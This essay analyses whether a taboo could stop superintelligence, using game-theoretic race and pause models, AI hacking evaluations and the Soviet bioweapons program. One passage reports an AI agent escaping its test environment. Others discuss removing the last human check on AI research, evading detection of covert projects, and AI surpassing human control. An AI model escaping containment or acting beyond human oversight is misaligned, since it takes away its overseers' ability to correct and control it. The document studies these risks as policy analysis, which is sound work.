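Everyone can see a public release, and nobody can seriously dispute that it happened. Governments already use release as a checkpoint. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary system that lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. But by the time a company releases a model, it has finished building it and may have used it internally for months. A taboo on release would be a use norm, like the ban on using poison gas. Violations would be easy to see, but a government could still build superintelligence and keep it to itself. Pachocki wants developers to have their safety checks ready by the time anyone first uses a model. First use comes before release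 but is much harder for outsiders to see.

A declared intention to build superintelligence would be the earliest sign of a violation. Under the British draft, prosecutors could quote a company's published goals as evidence. But this sign would also be the easiest to hide, because a company could delete the word "superintelligence" from its website and train the same models under the name of research assistants. Hiding the aim would make recruitment harder, since the company could no longer openly appeal to people who share it. A secret state project would not announce its aim at all.

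### A word with two meanings

The US government has changed the vocabulary too. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". The next day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence (The News International, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency*, 2026). A week later Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). According to Politico, Trump wanted to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs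 Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026).

In the new official usage, a program that sorts a tax office's mail counts as "super intelligence." An American who hears that superintelligence should be illegal might reasonably think of that program and find a ban absurd. In Tannenwald's account, stigmatization begins when people put an activity in a separate category from things it resembles, whereas the renaming puts superintelligence back in the same category as ordinary products.

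A taboo can still attach to a word with two meanings if people have another way to tell the meanings apart. National laws on cloning add the word "reproductive" to distinguish making a baby from copying an embryo for research. Campaigners against superintelligence could also choose a new term, but it would be harder to understand because it wouldn't refer to anything as familiar as a baby.

The order binds only American agencies, so a promise by the United States and China not to build "super intelligence" would have to define the term. The renaming could also backfire on the White House, because if campaigners make the term disgraceful, the government will have applied it to all of its own AI.

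### Blurred edges and a clear centre

Supporters of a taboo can reply that people don't need an exact boundary to share a sense of horror. Disagreement between societies about whether cousins may marry has not made marriage between siblings acceptable, nor have governments' arguments about tear gas made nerve gas acceptable. Similarly, people who disagree about whether today's models are superintelligent could agree that nobody should build a system that outthinks everyone and can't be switched off.

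The reply works for judging a finished act, but developers approach superintelligence gradually. A developer would pass through the blurred cases to reach the clear one, and would earn money from each improvement, whereas marrying a cousin is not a step towards marrying a sibling. On Anthropic's measure, OpenAI's models went from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3, and neither step looked shameful. By the time everyone agreed that a system was superintelligent, condemning its makers might not help.

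Campaigners could avoid this by condemning an earlier act, such as deliberately handing AI research to systems that people can't oversee. Kaplan explicitly opposes self-improvement without oversight, and Altman and Brockman reject any development that surrenders human control. Critics such as Coxon would presumably agree, so a taboo on this act would start with support from both sides.

Accidents might help people picture what a violation looks like. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its test environment. Like a gas attack, an escape happens at a particular moment and leaves records. But nobody at OpenAI chose it, so people can treat it as a fault to repair rather than a crime.

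An engineer ordered to remove the last human check would recognise the order as a deliberate choice. Carrying it out might mean changing one line in a configuration file, so a foreign government would probably learn of it only if that engineer or a colleague disclosed it.

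## Whether the promise of decisive advantage defeats a taboo

A government would order an engineer to remove the last human check only if it expected to gain a great deal. Armies gave up gas partly because it was of little use against a prepared enemy. Superintelligence might be more useful than any earlier weapon, and if leaders believe that, a taboo on building it would have to overcome a much stronger temptation than the taboo on gas did.

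### The claim about military innovation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". A country that invents a better missile is ahead in missiles until its rivals copy the design, but one with superintelligence could also be first to develop the defence against that missile, and whatever came next. The paper compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

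The argument depends on speed. In one example, a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, then makes 10,000 copies. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A six-month lead would then matter as much as a five-year lead does today.

They distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could beat its rivals in most conflicts, for example by using a cyberweapon to destroy a country's power and water systems, but its rivals' nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat those weapons, perhaps with sensors that reveal every submarine, a way to find every mobile launcher, or defences that stop a retaliatory strike. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive advantage, because a rival with working nuclear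 weapons can refuse to surrender.

The comparison with the Aztecs leaves out the time it takes to build hardware. A superintelligent system might design a missile shield in a week, but somebody would still have to manufacture and deploy the interceptors, and rivals could watch that happen. A cyberweapon, however, needs no factory, and an attacker can use it on the day it is ready.

Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary halt because armed forces want the very abilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking. They call a treaty without verification toothless, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They also expect leaders to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they think they would otherwise lose to a rival.

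They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. His limit gives some hope that people who badly want a weapon can still restrain themselves. But calculations put the risk below the limit, so nobody had to give up the bomb, and Germany had already been defeated by the time of the test.

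### What AI is already worth to hackers and codebreakers

If leads in AI matter anywhere today, they should matter in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model first completed the attack on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

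The network's designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours. The median cost was $168. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

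*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, measured attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". AI hacking skill is rising fast, but the models still fail against some targets, and a country's nuclear command system is presumably better protected than a typical company.

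Models went from always failing to always succeeding on AISI's network in one generation, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in a cyber conflict. But such a lead might not last. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that a leading Chinese model released in June 2026 was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and matched one from four months earlier in hacking. AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it warned that they might not match the frontier's latest jumps. A state that is four to six months ahead could do serious damage in that time, but it would have to turn its lead into a more durable advantage before others caught up.

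Codebreaking is a possible example. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Governments prize such discoveries because an agency that keeps one secret may be able to read a rival's messages without the rival knowing. The companies told the US government first, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are restricting access to the research.

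The same announcement also shows why this kind of advantage may be short-lived. Two companies made the discovery independently, and they pointed out that there are laboratories outside the United States too. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets before the announcement. Rival governments following the same news would have had trouble telling how large an advantage the United States had gained.

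These cases make it hard to argue that AI, like gas, has little military value. None comes close to a strategic monopoly, since none threatens a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the systems involved fall well short of the campaigners' definition of superintelligence. A government could therefore keep its hacking and codebreaking tools while promising not to build superintelligence, much as armies kept useful lasers when they renounced blinding ones. But OpenAI's models became better at hacking because the company kept improving their general capabilities, so generals would have to give up the next round of improvement just after benefiting from the last one.

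### How the prize could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions, which seem to make a race necessary, also make it self-defeating.

They first ask when superintelligence could be decisive. If it improved military power gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects or interfere before the leader pulled away. To be decisive, it would therefore have to arrive as a sudden leap, and it would also have to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.

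But a rival that expects such a leap has good reason to prevent it. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. The leader would avoid this danger in only three cases. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either. Second, the leader might hide the project, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely. Third, its rivals might think they could still win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

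Better security can keep spies from stealing the research and erasing the leader's advantage, but it also gives rivals more reason to attack.

If the leader finishes anyway, a sudden leap in capability would leave its engineers very little time to adapt their methods of control, and a system that can defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the system stays obedient, the few people who command it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

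People who disagree with the argument's conclusion agree most with its claim about the danger of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to sabotage any bid for a strategic monopoly, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. An insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might damage the cooling system. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim might not realise it was under attack. Burying the data centres would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

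The threat of sabotage is attractive for a taboo without inspectors because saboteurs don't need permission to enter. But they do need to know which project to attack. If the forbidden work is happening inside an ordinary data centre, a rival might miss it or, worse, attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Partly to prevent this mistake, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so their alternative to an unenforceable treaty would still involve inspection.

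In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman expected any such project to need the largest data centres, which are visible by satellite. They acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread across several sites, would make the work harder to control. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, so it is less safe to assume that rivals would notice a project in time to attack it.

They also give an example in which the decision depends heavily on what a government believes about its rival. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally disastrous. It will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. In their other example, described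 earlier, being about 11% sure was enough, because that example counts war and the loss of democracy among the harms of racing and treats a Chinese victory as much less of a disaster. Their argument gives a state good reasons to prefer mutual restraint, but whether it will act on that preference depends on how much it fears being the only one to hold back.

### The two-state game with a smaller prize

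In the game described earlier, a state gained 3 from mutual restraint and 4 from racing alone, so it did better by racing whatever its rival did. Suppose the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe reduce the value of racing alone to 2 and everything else stays the same. As before, c is the stigma of racing and d is the probability of exposure.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
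| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 − cd | 1 − cd |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p. With no stigma, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, so a state should hold back if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will. This is now an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, and the obstacle to restraint is distrust.

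Even a weak stigma now helps. With stigma included, the state needs to be sure of its rival with probability

p ≥ (1 − cd) / 2

If c is 2 and the chance of exposure is one in five, cd is 0.4 and the state needs 30% confidence instead of 50%. In the original game, the same stigma would not have changed the state's choice, because racing was better whenever cd was below 1.

Leaders could value winning alone at 2 even if they thought superintelligence would be useful. If winning alone is worth 4 when all goes well and a catastrophe is worth 0, a 50% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected value of winning to 2. If a catastrophe is worth −20, a chance of about 8% does the same.

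Each government would also have to believe that its rival saw the danger. If Beijing valued winning alone at 2 but thought that Washington still valued it at 4, it would expect Washington to race, so it would do better to race too. Private warnings from scientists to their own leaders can't solve this problem. A public taboo might help, because each government could see the other's officials and scientists condemning the work, though it would have to judge whether they meant it.

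The 50% threshold again assumes that holding back alone is only mildly bad for the state. If it means living under the rival's control and is worth −5 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 86% sure that the rival will hold back too. Good detection of secret projects could make it that confident. Poor detection gave 56% confidence in the earlier example, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 86% one.

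### An agreement with a clock

In these games, states make the choice only once. A taboo would have to last for years, during which both states could keep buying chips for ordinary uses. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens to a pause as those chips accumulate.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, whose ideas gradually spread. If the leader stops, the follower does not catch up in six months, because the closer it gets, the less it has left to learn. In a simplified version where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the number of months it needs is

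ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is how much faster it initially progresses through this learning than through its own research. If δ is 0.13 and u is 3.9, the follower needs about 12 months.

Gan takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then fits a fuller version of the model to them. In that version, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. That share can't be checked directly, but CAISI found that a Chinese model was about six months behind, which is consistent with the gap Gan uses.

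Suppose both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so that their computing capacity doubles every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same. But if the follower secretly restarts its research, it can use all the new chips, so the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner it will catch up. It would need 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 months after a two-year pause.

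This catch-up time is the leader's response window. If the leader discovers the secret work within this window, it can restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. Gan's model does not include any delay in restarting, at least in the main example.

### What deters a secret advance

Gan gives each country four payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2, an open race is worth 1, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring each country does better by advancing.

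The numbers come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one gets ahead and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and development costs 0.8. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that makes it.

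Monitoring has some chance of exposing a secret project each month. If it does so within the response window, the other country restarts and the cheat ends up in an open race worth 1. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 3.2. A country will keep its promise if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Here m is the average number of discoveries a month, w is the response window in months, and e^(−mw) is the chance that the project stays hidden for the whole window. T is the payoff from an unanswered advance, R is the payoff from an open race, and C is the payoff from mutual restraint. With Gan's numbers, the condition holds when m × w is at least about 0.383.

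At the start of the pause, when w is 12 months, m must be about 0.032. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project, and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains only 0.7 over mutual restraint if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. Most people would expect much better detection from a safe agreement, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

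As the window shrinks, monitors have to work faster, which costs more. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m, the number of discoveries a month. Each country gains 1.5 more from the agreement than from an open race, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 0.056 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by that figure gives the critical window, 6.89 months. After 18.9 months, the follower can catch up faster than this, and enough monitoring to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

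| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time to discovery that still deters cheating, in months | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the agreement.

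Small changes can greatly shift the date when the agreement would end. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. A two-month delay in restarting would bring the end forward to month 10.9, as would computing capacity that doubled every three months instead of six. If the two countries also verified that both were doing equally good safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and last until month 25.5. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to slow the growth of computing capacity.

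A pause is hardest to sustain between rivals that are nearly equal. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing capacity as the leader, it would catch up 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at Gan's prices. Each further improvement in China's chip supply would therefore make a pause harder to sustain, even if Chinese models stayed just as far behind.

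Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative and do not measure any real country. The model includes the money and staff that monitoring requires but leaves out the harm it does to a state's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason states refuse inspectors. Including that harm would make an inspected agreement harder to reach than the dates suggest. That harm would matter less for a taboo without inspection, because neither country has to let the other in.

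The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In Gan's scenario, the leader would eventually restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the follower's own research is much slower. A secret advance would help the follower only if it could use its temporary lead at once. A few months' lead in hacking or codebreaking would be useful, but nothing in the evidence so far suggests it would let the follower dictate terms.

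### When nobody is checking

With no monitoring, m is zero, a secret project is certain to stay hidden, and the deterrence condition fails (2.2 against 1.5). A longer response window makes no difference, because a country can't respond to a project it never learns about. Dismantling chips would slow a secret project but wouldn't deter a country from starting one.

Under a taboo without inspectors, governments would still have spies, satellites and informers, so m would be low but not zero. Governments pay for these anyway, so the cost limit behind the 18.9-month figure might not apply. Whether they deterred cheating would depend on how quickly they could discover a secret project. If discovery took two years on average, national intelligence would deter cheating for about the first ten months of Gan's pause, but if it took five years, it would not deter cheating even on the first day.

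Gan also assumes that every discovery is public and true. An intelligence agency may instead have only an unclear photograph and a biased informer. If it acts on a false report, it restarts the race needlessly, and if it waits for better evidence, it may lose the chance to respond in time.

A taboo could also change the payoffs. Gan sets the value of control at four times the value of survival, but says that no evidence guides this choice. A government that valued control at only twice survival would gain nothing by cheating, even with no monitoring. Its leaders might value control this little if they thought it shameful to dominate the rest of the world through a machine. Fear could also change their preferences. If leaders thought that advancing alone carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe, instead of 20%, they would prefer mutual restraint to a successful secret advance. Gan's prisoner's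 dilemma would then become Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. At 40%, a country would need to be about 67% sure that its rival was holding back before it would do the same.

If leaders keep Gan's original values and there is no monitoring, a secret advance is worth 0.7 more to them than mutual restraint. For a taboo to restrain them, they would have to feel at least that much shame even if nobody found out. This 0.7 is almost half of what each country gains from the agreement.

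Weaker shame could make matters worse by discouraging a response to cheating without preventing the cheating itself. Suppose that leaders in both countries would feel shame if they resumed development for any reason, and that this lowered their payoff by 0.5. Cheating would still be worth 2.7, more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. But a government that discovered the cheating would get only 0.5 by racing, against 0.6 by waiting, so it would wait. The cheating government would know this, so the risk of discovery would not deter it.

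Fear of catastrophe can have the same effect. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made racing safe enough, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A more convincing case that racing is suicidal therefore makes it harder for a government to threaten to race in reply.

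The great powers that signed the Geneva Protocol guarded against violations by keeping stockpiles of gas for retaliation. A similar norm for AI would condemn the first government to resume development but excuse one that resumed in response. Without inspectors, however, any government that wanted to resume could claim that its rival had resumed first.

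## Whether a taboo would push development into secret state programs

A government that wanted to resume development could classify the work and keep condemning it in public, without having to accuse its rival of anything. Opponents of a ban expect something like this. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that if the West banned the research, it would move to less regulated countries and China would speed up its "stealth state projects". According to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, opponents in the United States say that a ban would drive research underground or hand it to less trustworthy states.

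Research can move abroad only if some countries reject the taboo. Secret state programs are a harder problem because they could appear even if every government had publicly accepted the taboo. The argument is that companies developing frontier AI openly would stop, but governments would still want what the companies were building and would continue the work in classified projects. Those projects would be less safe than the companies were, and fewer people could hold them to account. Rival governments, unable to see inside, would assume the worst and start projects of their own.

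If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have only a 33% chance, so each step needs its own evidence. Campaigners are trying to bring about the first step, which would also make a secret project cheaper, because a government could take over idle chips and hire engineers who didn't mind the stigma.

There is some evidence for the second step. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Persuasion reports that the company had to disable both. A taboo would have to change the minds of officials like these as well as the public. For the later steps, the best evidence comes from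 biological weapons.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in secret in 1928, when no treaty forbade making them. By the late 1960s the program was doing badly. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, so most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a former weapons scientist who said the military command considered shutting the program down.

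Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped save the Soviet biological weapons program. He wanted money to bring Western genetic engineering to the country, and he reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the program and wanted to expand it.

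Meanwhile, Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that this text omitted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

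At the end of 1971, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The program kept growing after that, although it was now illegal.

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, about half the staff worked on new weapons and the rest on cures and antidotes. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Seven or eight factories were ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

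In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not make the Soviet Union admit investigators, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979, acknowledged that the military was responsible. American scientists who visited that year found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Until then, the deaths had not settled whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

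Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main laboratories, was the first insider to give Western governments a detailed account of the program. He defected to Britain in October 1989, according to Leitenberg, though Zilinskas says March. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev denied it existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. Soviet military officers were also lying to him about it.

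Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he writes that nearly every important government institution played a role in the Soviet biological weapons program. Also in 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program. He promised to abolish it but left the officers who ran it in their posts. Russia also agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, then let the negotiations over access lapse by 1996. Western aid for converting the civilian sites got outsiders into those sites, but three military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

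### The American renunciation

By contrast, Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. No treaty required this, and the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, with journalists watching, and converted the laboratories to other uses.

American biological weapons work did not move into a secret program, with one small exception. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that CIA officials had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. That breach was far smaller than a program with dozens of laboratories and factories.

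The American government had little reason to continue in secret, because its officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use and they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The second step of the displacement argument therefore failed, so the third never followed. This gives campaigners some hope, but only if governments come to believe that superintelligence also has little military use. If leaders still believe it would let them defeat every rival, the Soviet case is the closer precedent.

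The renunciation also failed to reassure Moscow. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial. A tour could confirm that one building no longer made weapons, but not that the work had stopped elsewhere.

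### Whether the ban caused the secrecy

The Soviet Union kept its weapons work secret long before the ban. In 1938 its defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germ weapons if an enemy did so first. Making these weapons was legal, but the leadership still thought he had been grossly indiscreet. The secret work was also dangerous before the ban. In 1937 the deputy director of a weapons institute caught plague during an experiment, travelled to Moscow without knowing he had it and infected two other people, and all three died.

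The ban can't explain the decision to expand either. Zilinskas attributes it to six factors, most of which would have existed without the ban. There was already a program to build on, a civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover, and leading scientists wanted money. The armed forces liked to copy new Western technology and thought better biological weapons would help in a war with the United States or China. Leaders also thought they could probably keep the program secret.

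In the Soviet case, a state program continued when it was supposed to end. This isn't displacement in the strict sense, because no open weapons industry had stopped work and pushed its customers into secrecy. The convention failed to end the program, but didn't cause it to continue.

The ban made the Soviet program more valuable in one way. An enemy that trusted the convention would be less likely to prepare defences, so new Soviet agents could surprise it. The Soviet Union could not deter anyone with weapons it could not admit to having, but it gained an advantage over countries that had disarmed. A taboo on frontier AI could create the same temptation to cheat on a larger scale.

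The ban also made the program more secret. It had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was about to become illegal. Very few officials had the special clearance it required, so hardly anyone could ask whether the weapons were useful or the laboratories safe.

### How far Moscow believed that Washington was cheating

Soviet scientists who worked on biological weapons had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing its own. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but others may have believed it. The KGB usually claimed that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. This was false, but it closely resembled what the Soviet Union was doing with Biopreparat.

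From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a covert American program continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, before the Soviet decision.

Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this operation did not affect the decision. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained never mention the false messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Zilinskas gives more weight to general distrust, which he calls an important factor, but he assumes that the most senior intelligence officers knew the truth.

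Both accounts fit the view that belief in American cheating did more to win support for the program than to inspire it. Ovchinnikov wanted research funds and Smirnov wanted a stronger program, and both could use the claim that the Americans were ahead. An officer who doubted the claim would have had trouble proving that nothing was happening in thousands of American laboratories.

An official in Beijing or Washington who wanted a secret AI project could use the same argument, and without inspectors a sceptical colleague could not easily rebut it. Even if one state stopped development completely, its rival might assume it was continuing in secret and start a secret project of its own, so the last step of the displacement argument could happen without the others.

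Western governments tended to underestimate the Soviet biological weapons program. They suspected violations but learned the program's scale only from defectors. Without inspection, a government can miss a secret program or suspect one that doesn't exist.

### What a secret AI program would need

Biopreparat was relatively easy to hide because its equipment looked like a vaccine factory's. AI chips also have innocent uses, but large numbers of them are harder to buy and power unnoticed.

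| | Biopreparat | A secret AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laboratories and fermenters like those of drug companies | Thousands to millions of advanced chips |
| Power | Ordinary industrial supply | At least 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Staff | Tens of thousands, few of whom could leave the country | Possibly hundreds, and fewer as AI takes over research |
| Money | State budget and civilian products | State budget, with no customers for the secret model |
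| Outside ideas | Published Western genetics | Few new ones if open research also stops |

A great power could afford the chips. At the 2025 price quoted earlier, 100,000 H100s would cost around $3.1 billion, a small fraction of what the United States spends on intelligence each year. But Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could track purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre equipment. Tracking purchases would reveal little about a state that used chips it already had.

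Scher expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past covert weapons programs, because it leaves little physical trace. This seems right when the comparison is with nuclear programs, which have reactors and enrichment plants. It is less obvious for biological weapons, since Biopreparat operated at dozens of sites for years before a defector explained what they were for.

Secret programs are also vulnerable through their staff. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips, and they propose tracking these people. Scher adds that police could pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join. But a rival state's police are unlikely to do this to their own government's project.

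The Soviet record also suggests that insiders expose state secrets less often than campaigners hope. If Biopreparat had an average staff of 10,000, which is probably too low, and one of them gave the West a full account in the 17 years after 1972, each person's chance of exposing the program in a given year was about one in 170,000, compared with the one in 1,000 used in the earlier calculation about leaks. At the Soviet rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have only a 0.6% chance of exposure each year. One defection from a police state is weak evidence about an American project, which would have to keep its secret from a free press, but it may be a fair guide to a Chinese one.

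The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expects insiders to report violations partly because they fear superintelligence. That fear could raise the leak rate well above Biopreparat's. But the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that AGI could carry out research with far fewer people than earlier secret projects needed.

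A developer that went secret would also lose its users. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists this among the common objections to the idea that a company could hide rapid AI progress, since training powerful models might require serving an up-to-date version to many customers. Customers also find faults that a small group of testers would miss. A government could partly make up for the loss by having its own officials and soldiers use the system, but each additional user would know something about it.

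Finally, a secret program would lose some of the ideas that open researchers supply. The American scientists who pioneered genetic engineering published their methods in the early 1970s, and Biopreparat used them. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 also followed work visible in the American program before 1969. The convention did not restrict civilian genetics, so the Soviet program kept getting new ideas from it. A ban that covered frontier AI research as well as finished systems would reduce the supply of new ideas, though a secret program could still use everything published before the ban.

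### Why a secret program might fall behind

Plan A, the inspected slowdown described earlier, gives the most detailed reason to expect a secret program to lose. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors might fail to trace and used them for a military project.

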